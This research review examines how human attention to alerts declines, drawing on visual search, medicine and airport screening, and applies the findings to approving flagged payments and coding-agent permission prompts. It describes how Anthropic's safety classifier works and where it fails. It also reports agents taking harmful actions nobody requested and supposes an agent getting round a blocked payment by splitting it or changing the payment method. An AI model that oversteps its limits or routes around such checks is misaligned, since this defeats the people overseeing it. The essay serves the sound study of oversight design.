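The first explanation comes from signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a bad item from a good one. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before calling an item bad. People who rarely see bad items may come to need more evidence, so they miss more bad items but also reject fewer good ones.

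*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's searches when targets were rare with their searches when about half of the displays contained a target. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer "absent", with their decision criterion shifting by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, a very large shift. Their sensitivity, or ability to distinguish displays with a target from those without, did not change reliably. The average shift may be too high, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, possibly because journals published striking results more readily. Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

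The other explanation is that people give up the search too early. If few displays contain a target, they learn to answer "absent" after a shorter look. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people answered about a quarter of a second faster on the trials leading up to a missed tool than on those leading up to one they found.

The two explanations, a shift in the decision criterion and early quitting, are compatible. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that both the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, and proposed that prevalence affects each separately. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) disputes the role of early quitting in moving displays, so its finding may not apply to bills, which are static.

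Eye tracking can distinguish targets that people never look at from targets that they look at but fail to report. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 32 students who searched displays of 24 letters for a T or an O. One display in five contained a target. In the ordinary version of the task, the students missed 32 percent of the targets. They never looked directly at 17.8 percent of the targets, which leaves about 14 percent that they looked at but did not report. When they correctly answered that a display had no target, they had looked directly at only 16 or 17 of the 24 letters on average.

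The explanations predict different mistakes in a payment queue. An owner who stops looking too soon would spend less and less time on each bill and miss even obvious errors if they are low on the page. The software could help by showing the reason for the flag first, with the old and new account numbers side by side. An owner who needs too much evidence before calling a bill wrong would see both numbers and approve the bill anyway. For that owner, a phone call to the supplier would help more than a clearer screen.

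The criterion also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was almost one standard deviation larger when people learned after each answer whether it was right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some related tasks, people who got no feedback shifted in the opposite direction. As threatening faces became rarer, for example, they began to count milder faces as threatening.

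Owners rarely get immediate feedback on an approved bill, so laboratory results obtained with feedback may overstate how far the owner's criterion would move. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found three times as many misses when tools were rare. An owner might also react like the people judging faces and start to question harmless bills as the bad ones disappear.

### Alarms that are usually false

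In experiments published in 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had students work on a main task while alarms went off. Either 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they answered about half of the alarms when half were true. Most of the others answered all of the alarms or none.

In a payment queue, the share of flags that mark a wrong payment is both the prevalence studied in the search experiments and the reliability studied in the alarm experiments. Together, the experiments suggest that false alarms, by lowering that share, make the owner less likely to read a flag properly and more likely to miss a wrong payment when reading one.

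Matching would be a serious problem at the example firm, where only 7 percent of flags are real, because the owner would look properly at only about one flag in 14. An owner has better options than the students did, since the software can show why it flagged a bill and hold the payment until someone responds. The share of true alarms in the experiments was also far above the firm's 7 percent, so they do not show whether matching continues at that level. A business that wants to stay closer to the tested range could use the narrow setting, at which about 23 percent of flags are real, but the detector would miss more problem bills.

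People also stop noticing a warning because they have seen it many times, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues studied this over days and weeks in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them computer security warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention fell with repetition and recovered at least partly between workdays, but it still declined over the week.

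Some of the warnings looked different each time they appeared, and people's attention to these fell substantially less. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own phones. Over the three weeks, people heeded the standard warnings less and less but continued to heed the changing ones at a high rate.

This is some of the best evidence for owners because it covers weeks of ordinary use instead of an hour in a laboratory. It also suggests that a day's rest from flags helps. Security warnings differ from flagged bills in two ways that could matter. A warning tends to use the same words each time, while a flagged bill names a particular supplier and amount, so owners might get used to flags more slowly. People can also heed a warning just by refusing, but an owner has to work out which flagged bills are wrong.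 A new color on the approval screen might get the owner to look, but the owner would still have to find out whether the goods arrived.

### People checking an AI system's work

The classic experiments predate AI agents whose output looks finished and plausible even when it is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, had a defect that made a visible check fail, or had a silent defect that passed the checks.

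The participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed. They often missed silent defects, and were highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and some saw the evidence but misread it. In earlier interviews with the researchers, 12 regular users of AI gave similar accounts of their own habits. One described checking the AI's work at first and then, once it was doing well, thinking, "Okay, I can offload this."

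A flag works somewhat like the failed check, since the owner learns from it that something may be wrong and roughly where. That favors exception review for errors the software can detect. An invoice backed by a false delivery record is more like a silent defect. Adding up the lines and confirming the total is a generic check, which cannot reveal that the goods never came.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44 percent of the errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and wrongly disputed 10 percent of the correct ratings. Planted errors made up about a quarter of what they judged, so rarity is a poor explanation for the misses. The experts caught 51 percent of the errors in which the AI reported something that was not there, compared with 40 percent of those in which it left something out. People reviewing bills may also miss omissions more often, since an improper charge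 appears on the page but a missing credit for returned goods does not.

Judging a teaching video is more subjective than checking an invoice, so owners may do better than 44 percent on plain errors. Still, the result gives owners reason to doubt their own or a vendor's assumption that a person will catch most of the mistakes they are shown.

Better review screens may help less than they seem to. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people verify an AI agent's work. People given a long display of the agent's steps and summaries missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

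Faster reviews help an owner because each flag takes less time to check. The extra confidence is a risk if it leads the owner to trust the agent with larger payments. None of these three papers tests the situation an owner would face, in which the same person spends months checking an AI system that is nearly always right.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Many plausible remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues list others that fell short. Showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at made no difference. Recording them on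 video improved detection overall, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones.

Forced delays did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory, so disabling a product's approve button for ten seconds may not make the owner read the bill. The owner could easily spend that time looking at something else.

Becker and colleagues tested the one successful method in more detail. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays for a letter T, which appeared in 10 percent of them. One version added a burst of 50 displays in the middle, half of them with a target, and another scattered 50 extra displays through the task, all with a target. After each extra display, students saw whether they had missed a target. Both versions improved detection of targets in the ordinary displays, and neither increased the false alarm rate, which stayed below 2.2 percent.

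In the eye-tracking experiment, scattered test displays raised detection from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. The students looked sooner at letters resembling the target that appeared most often in the tests, but they did not look at more letters. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. In a test where 160 students searched for both a T and an O, some students saw the same letter in every display, and they got no better at finding the other letter. An owner who practices on planted duplicate invoices may therefore learn to catch only duplicates. The planted items would have to include changed bank details, inflated prices and whatever else the owner most needs to catch.

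Planted bills would also have to be fairly common. In the first experiment, the scattered displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 percent. The example firm has 54 flags in its queue, four of them real, so it would need about 13 planted bills a month to reach 25 percent. These would add about an hour of work, at five minutes each. Under per-item approval, the firm would need about 327 planted bills to reach the same share. So this remedy is practical only for a short queue, and only if the software makes it impossible to pay a planted bill.

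*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images into screening did no better than having two people read each image. A business that can afford a second reader for its largest payments may not need planted test bills for them, but a sole owner does not have that choice.

The title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) names two more methods that can reduce misses. The motivation result offers some hope for owners, who care more about the outcome than a student earning course credit does, though they may care about the money without being interested in invoices. False feedback changes what people believe about their own performance by telling them that they have missed targets when they have not. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment with mammograms in which exaggerated feedback about misses led people to report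 cancer too readily. Few owners would keep using software that gave them false information about their mistakes, and those who believed it might start refusing good bills.

The simplest remedy is to let people correct their previous answer. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people who could do this missed 10 percent of the rare tools, compared with 31 percent for those who could not. Before making corrections, the first group had missed 27 percent. Nearly all of their corrections fixed a miss. They had evidently noticed many of the tools but pressed the wrong key out of habit.

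This applies mainly to quick, repetitive decisions. The participants took less than three seconds per display on average, which is closer to an owner swiping through approvals on a phone than to one reading an invoice. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, so slips of this kind are less likely to explain the cancers that experts missed in the study by Evans and colleagues. A payment system could hold each approved payment for ten minutes so that the owner can cancel it. The delay would make almost no difference to an ordinary bill, and for a wire it may be the owner's last chance to stop the payment. But it wouldn't help an owner who read a fraudulent new account number and believed it was real.

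## Approval prompts in coding agents: an experiment and usage records

Programmers who use coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on the user's computer, have faced much the same choice as the business owner. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission before most commands and file changes. A programmer may get dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, and answering them is a form of per-item approval.

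In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing approval prompts with a form of exception review called auto mode, now the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An AI model called the classifier checks the agent's riskier actions, and a person hears about very few of them. Anthropic supported the change with an experiment and usage records. This evidence is closer to the owner's situation than pictures of luggage, because people were judging an AI agent's proposed actions while they had other work to finish.

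### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

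The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Given the same commands, the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had rejected. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
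| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0 percent, so the human check would have added very little.

The testers also did worst on the commands that the classifier missed. They rejected only 5 percent of these, compared with about 15 percent of the commands that it blocked. The missed commands presumably looked harmless to many people. A business owner's mistakes may overlap less with those of payment software, because the owner can know things that the software has no record of.

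Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Turan assumed a decline of this kind for simulated reviewers, and this experiment found one in real people. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, because testers who approved everything instantly may have got through more prompts and so made up a larger share of the late group. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt.

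Even 17 percent is far below the 70 percent of rare targets that Wolfe's volunteers caught. But those volunteers knew what to look for and had nothing else to do, whereas the testers were trying to complete a coding task. An owner who approves bills between customers is more like the testers.

### How far to trust the 13.6 percent

The testers probably did worse than programmers would on their own projects. They had no files or customers of their own to lose, and some may have thought that a bad command could do little damage in a test environment. But other features of the experiment should have made the task easier, since the command was clearly dangerous and people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful.

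Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean either that about one tester in seven reads every prompt carefully and the rest read none, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. An owner who reads each bill carefully would have much less reason to worry in the first case.

Anthropic also sells the product, and its article argues for a change the company had already decided to make. The article gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in the experiment. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Tests from earlier in the year suggest that the classifier rarely blocked good actions, but readers can't confirm this for the experiment's sessions.

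The company's other comparison used real work sessions from May to June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and the company's safety systems had flagged them for review. An AI model then graded the harm in each. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

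This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but its weakness is that users chose their own mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's rate would look lower even if the two modes were equally safe.

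### What a 97 percent approval rate can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users are clicking by reflex.

The approval rate by itself is weak evidence of whether people read what they approve. A perfect reviewer at the example firm would approve 99.5 percent of the bills. Most of Claude Code's prompts concern safe, routine commands, so an attentive programmer would approve nearly all of them too. To test whether people are reading, a researcher needs cases that should be rejected, such as the planted command.

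Developers' own accounts support the suspicion that they approve actions carelessly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one kind without close review.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as other developers to often approve some actions without close review (61 percent against 67 percent, a gap small enough to be chance). Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do so than those who did not (70 percent against 43 percent). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they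 adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more careless approval than the others for six of the seven kinds of action. This gives some reason to doubt that owners will read carefully because the money is theirs. People may have a reason to pay attention when the stakes are high and still fail to do so on the fortieth prompt of the day. However, the survey relied on self-reports, and its participants were not a representative sample.

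Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without scrutiny, though the survey can't establish that inspecting diffs caused the difference. For a bill, the nearest equivalent would be a display of what has changed since the last payment to the same supplier.

Many prompts give the reader much less than that. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. The paper gives the example of a short command that looks routine but runs whatever code is inside a script.

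### Rules that make the prompts go away

Claude Code users who tire of prompts can also write an allow-rule, which lets the agent run a certain kind of command without asking. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

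Few of these rules were narrow. About 5 percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent allowed anything run through a general programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission checks.

OpenAI saw similar behavior with its coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of users inside the company allowed every command beginning with "python." They also describe users who switched to full access out of frustration and others who approved commands without understanding them.

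So per-item approval can become much looser without anyone deciding that it should. The product still has an approval step, but the user's rules exempt most of the actions it was supposed to cover. A business owner could do the same by telling the software to always pay a particular card processor, because any number of merchants might bill the firm through it.

In a small study of 16 people, 13 said they used an "Always Allow" button just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), tested software that attaches a specific boundary to each "Always Allow," such as one part of the file system, instead of permitting everything the tool can do. The boundary limits the consequences when people press the button without reading the prompt. Aion's standing orders apply the same idea to bills.

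Rules that people write in advance may protect them less than they expect. In Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an AI agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The experiment compared approval of each action, automated review by a model, and standing rules that participants set before the day began, one for each kind of consequence.

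*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standing rules blocked less of the overreach than either alternative. Most of the overreaching actions got through because a person explicitly approved them during the day. These results count against exception review that depends entirely on the owner's rules, though one simulated day gave participants little chance to learn from mistakes and revise the rules.

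Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their own permission decisions. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just have been tired or in a hurry. Payment software that offers to stop asking about a supplier after ten approvals would make this mistake if the owner had not read the ten bills.

### Why users reject so many plans

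Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before changing anything. Users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic presents this as evidence that people scrutinize plans more.

They may well do so, because a plan arrives at a natural pause, is written in ordinary language, and covers a lot of work with one decision. But a plan also gives users far more to disagree with than a step such as listing the files in a folder, which few people have an opinion about. Users reject a plan in Claude Code by choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change, so a "rejection" may mean only that they want a different design or have thought of another feature.

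Other records suggest that this sort of disagreement is common. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. That rate is higher than the rejection rate for plans, and it concerns finished work.

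Users who often pushed back on a coding agent still let security flaws through. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back at roughly the same rate whether or not the agent wrote nearly all of the code. Yet sessions where it did introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. The sessions may have involved different kinds of project, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of review.

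Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar reasons for intervening. About 65 percent intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54 percent because it had chosen a poor approach. Only 34 percent intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

The 39 percent figure shows that people engage with plans, but not that they read them for safety. Planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many users notice would settle the question, but nobody appears to have done this. The same doubt would apply if payment software showed an owner a plan for Friday's payments. The owner might move the landlord's payment to the top and postpone the printer's without noticing that the landlord's account number had changed.

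### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Approval habits also change over months of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

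That reading is plausible but generous. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90 percent of steps. They interrupt most often to supply missing technical information or a correction, or because the agent is slow or stuck. Experienced users may also take on harder projects, which need more correction whatever the method of oversight. People who dislike working with an agent may stop long before their 750th session, so the most experienced group probably contains a larger share of people who trusted it from the start.

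The later survey found little sign that people make up for approving less carefully. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, but Wu and colleagues found no link between that freedom and using other safeguards. Only 20 percent of all developers surveyed logged or audited what their agents did.

Interrupting a coding agent works partly because a task takes many steps and the user can often undo the early ones. A payment is usually a single step, so the owner can interrupt it only if the software shows it and waits briefly before sending the money.

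### How auto mode handles an exception

Auto mode settles most actions without using the classifier. It first applies the user's own rules, except for very broad allow-rules, which it suspends. It then allows file reads and edits inside the project folder, with a few protected exceptions, because the user can review such edits later. The rest, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.

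Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. If that check flags an action, the model evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to approve an action.

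In March 2026, Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The next table gives the error rates from that test, which are no longer current, and applies them to the example firm's 1,000 monthly payments. The last two columns only illustrate how a second stage changes a queue, since no one has shown that payment software can match these rates.

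| Check | Good actions blocked | Bad actions missed | Flags a month at the example firm | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 89 | 5% |
| Fast check and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 8 | About half |

The second look would remove about 80 false alarms a month but let through about one more wrong payment every two months. At the earlier costs of $4 for a review and $1 for delay, removing those false alarms would save the firm about $405 a month. That saving would exceed the added losses if a typical wrong payment loses $500, but not if it loses several thousand.

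The 17 percent figure is also imprecise because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Payment software could make the same mistake by treating "pay the builder" as permission to pay the builder's new bank account, or last month's approval as covering a bill twice as large.

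At the time, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand. The August experiment suggests that such people are rare, which does not contradict the warning. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since March. After a trial with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on deliberately difficult artificial cases fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic says this figure does not apply to ordinary use.

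When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to do the job without calling a person. The user sees a notice and can approve the action anyway. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. If no one is available to answer, the action stays blocked by default and the agent carries on with other work.

Very few actions reach a person under this kind of design. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use of Codex, Trębacz and colleagues start with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where the agent could do little harm. A reviewing agent checked the other 720 and denied seven. The coding agent found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

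Sending blocked work back to the agent works well in programming, where there are often several acceptable ways to reach the same result. It could be dangerous with payments, because an agent that learns a large payment is blocked might split it into smaller ones or switch from a wire to a card. Payment software could let the agent fetch a missing delivery record but forbid it to change the payee, amount or payment method.

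Waiting for three blocks in a row before telling the owner is also a poor rule for bills. An agent usually only has to try once more after a command is wrongly blocked, but a wrongly blocked bill leaves a supplier unpaid, so the owner needs to know about the first block.

### From commands to bills

The testers caught less as a session went on. The example firm's owner, approving a day's 50 or so payments in one sitting, would finish near the point where testers caught only 5 percent. With fewer than three flags a day, the owner would always be at the start of a session, where testers caught 17 percent.

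If the owner did no better than the testers did early on, a firm whose detector flags 80 percent of wrong payments would stop only about 13.6 percent of them. At that catch rate, reviewing one of the example firm's flagged payments would pay for itself only when the possible loss is above about $490, compared with $83 at a catch rate of 80 percent.

Owners will probably do better than the testers did, because reviewing flagged bills differs from the experiment in three ways. A flagged bill comes with a reason for suspicion, while the dangerous command looked like any other prompt. A bill can usually wait until evening, but a permission prompt holds up the programmer's task. An owner also knows the suppliers, whereas the testers were working on someone else's project. How much each difference helps is unknown, so the experiment is better used as a reason to measure the owner's catch rate than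 as an estimate of it.

The classifier's 89 percent doesn't transfer to bill payment either. The text of a command often shows that it is dangerous, and the classifier can compare the command with what the user asked for, but a false invoice can look genuine. Anthropic notes that programmers can test software comparatively easily by running the code, while checking an agent's work in finance may take significant effort.

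## Records from people who handle alerts at work

An owner who adopts exception review will read flags for years. The laboratory volunteers searched for an hour or two, and Anthropic's testers worked through one session. Doctors and airport screeners have handled alerts for much longer, and their software records each response.

The records below come from hospitals, clinics and airports, although bank staff who check fraud and money-laundering alerts do work that is more like a business owner's review of flagged payments. The records are therefore a better guide to how attention changes over time than to how often people miss a bad payment.

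### Drug alerts that doctors override

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn that the dose is too high, the patient is allergic, or the drug interacts with another one. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. An override is much like an owner's approval of a flagged bill.

Doctors override most medication alerts in ordering systems. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46 to 96 percent. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also checked patients' records, and they judged between 29 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.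 A business owner might similarly approve a flagged bill because the supplier always charges extra in December.

The override rate is a very poor guide to which of these decisions were right. In one study in the review, prescribers overrode 81 percent of allergy alerts for outpatients, and reviewers judged 94 percent of the overrides appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) covers 4,120 alerts, issued over three years, about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78 percent of these alerts, but reviewers who examined 289 of the overrides judged only 29 percent appropriate.

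A high override rate alone does not show inattention, and neither does the 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. At the example firm, about four of the 54 monthly flags are real, so an owner who judged every flag correctly would override about 93 percent of them. An owner who rejected four of the flagged payments at random would have the same override rate but would stop only about one wrong payment every three months.

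*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) describes a system for doctors that produced 39,286 alerts in less than a year. The study's reviewers examined 382 of them and found only 28, or 7.3 percent, clinically relevant, which is very close to the share of real problems among the example firm's flags. The share among all the system's alerts was probably higher, because the reviewers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode.

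Overriding an alert inappropriately can harm patients. Only five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for such harm, and all five reported an increase in adverse drug effects.

### Too many alerts, or too many months

People might stop responding to alerts because they get too many at once or because they have been getting them for too long. Switching to a short queue should keep an owner attentive if the problem is the number of alerts, but it only delays the decline if the problem is time.

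In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations with records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centers in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

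Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10 percent less likely to accept one for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the reminder for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

If the 30 percent drop in the acceptance rate applied to every added reminder, two reminders per visit would produce 1.4 times as many acceptances as one. Three would produce 1.47 times as many, and four would produce 1.37 times as many. The median was 3.2 reminders per visit, so a typical clinician was already near the point where another reminder would not increase acceptances.

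The study compared different clinicians, though, and did not vary the number of reminders experimentally. Clinicians who got more reminders may have got less useful ones or had time to act on only one or two per visit. The drug alert data could not answer the question, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of those alerts, so the rate could hardly fall further.

To test the effect of time, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Only one peaked early and then dropped. It was for flu vaccines, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated already. Two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

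This is encouraging for an owner, but six reminders are not many, and none was a drug alert. By contrast, in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. People in the field experiment on phone permission warnings also became less likely to heed the standard warnings over three weeks.

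People may also override most alerts even when they receive few. In the study of kidney-related alerts, 544 of the 584 prescribers received 20 or fewer over three years, or at most about seven a year. They still overrode 70 percent on average, compared with 90.5 percent for the 40 prescribers who received more. The 544 also received other kinds of drug alert, which may have led them to expect little from any alert.

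Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later repeats 88 percent of the time. If a supplier always adds a delivery charge that is missing from the order, the same flag will appear every month. By the sixth month the owner will probably approve it on sight, even if the bank details have also changed. The firm could add the usual charge to its orders so that the flag stops appearing, and the software could list any new reason for a flag above the familiar one.

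More recent evidence also suggests that alerts often take more of staff's attention than they are worth. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, includes 48 studies of alerts from devices that monitor patients. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some cases, staff deliberately switched alarms off or avoided them.

Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. An owner who opens the payment app to check the bank balance may treat a flag the same way. The app could keep flags on a separate screen that the owner opens only to review them.

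### Planted threats at airports

Airports can measure how many bad items a reviewer misses, which an override rate can't show. In threat image projection, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button when they spot a threat, and the software immediately shows whether it added one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

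Airport screening software typically adds fake threats to the X-ray images of 1 to 4 percent of bags. This keeps threats from becoming so rare that screeners stop finding them (the low-prevalence effect), and it makes it possible to measure how often each screener catches them. Under EU rules, a screener whose catch rate is too low must take more training and pass a test before returning to work.

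The planted images seem to help. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not. Screeners there also said it made the work more engaging.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed one of the longest records, which covers 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The average catch rate rose to around 90 percent by the end, with no sign of attention wearing off. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have come to recognize the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10 percent of them each year.

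The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79 percent of the items in 1,184 tests, a lower rate than for planted images. But screeners who did better on the planted images also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50 percent higher odds of catching the item. Scores on planted images can therefore be used to compare screeners or track their improvement, but they somewhat overstate how well screeners perform.

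Even 79 percent is far higher than the 13.6 percent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected. A screener at the X-ray machine has no other task, usually works there for only about 20 minutes at a time, and knows that the airport is tracking their performance.

A longer session might not do much harm if the pace is reasonable. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 airport screeners worked for up to an hour at a time during a four-month study. Their catch rate held steady when the flow of bags was light or average, but when it was heavy, they sped up as the session went on and missed more. In an earlier study cited there, screeners with a heavy flow caught 94 percent of planted images at first and 87 percent after 30 minutes.

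### Objections to planted images

One objection is that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. About a third had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

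If screeners learn to look for the flaws, their scores will be a poor measure of how well they find real threats. The same researchers measured the effect in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), using a simulated task with 83 screeners. Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag were easier to find. The researchers estimated that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent without that flaw, instead of 11.7 percent, so the distortion was small.

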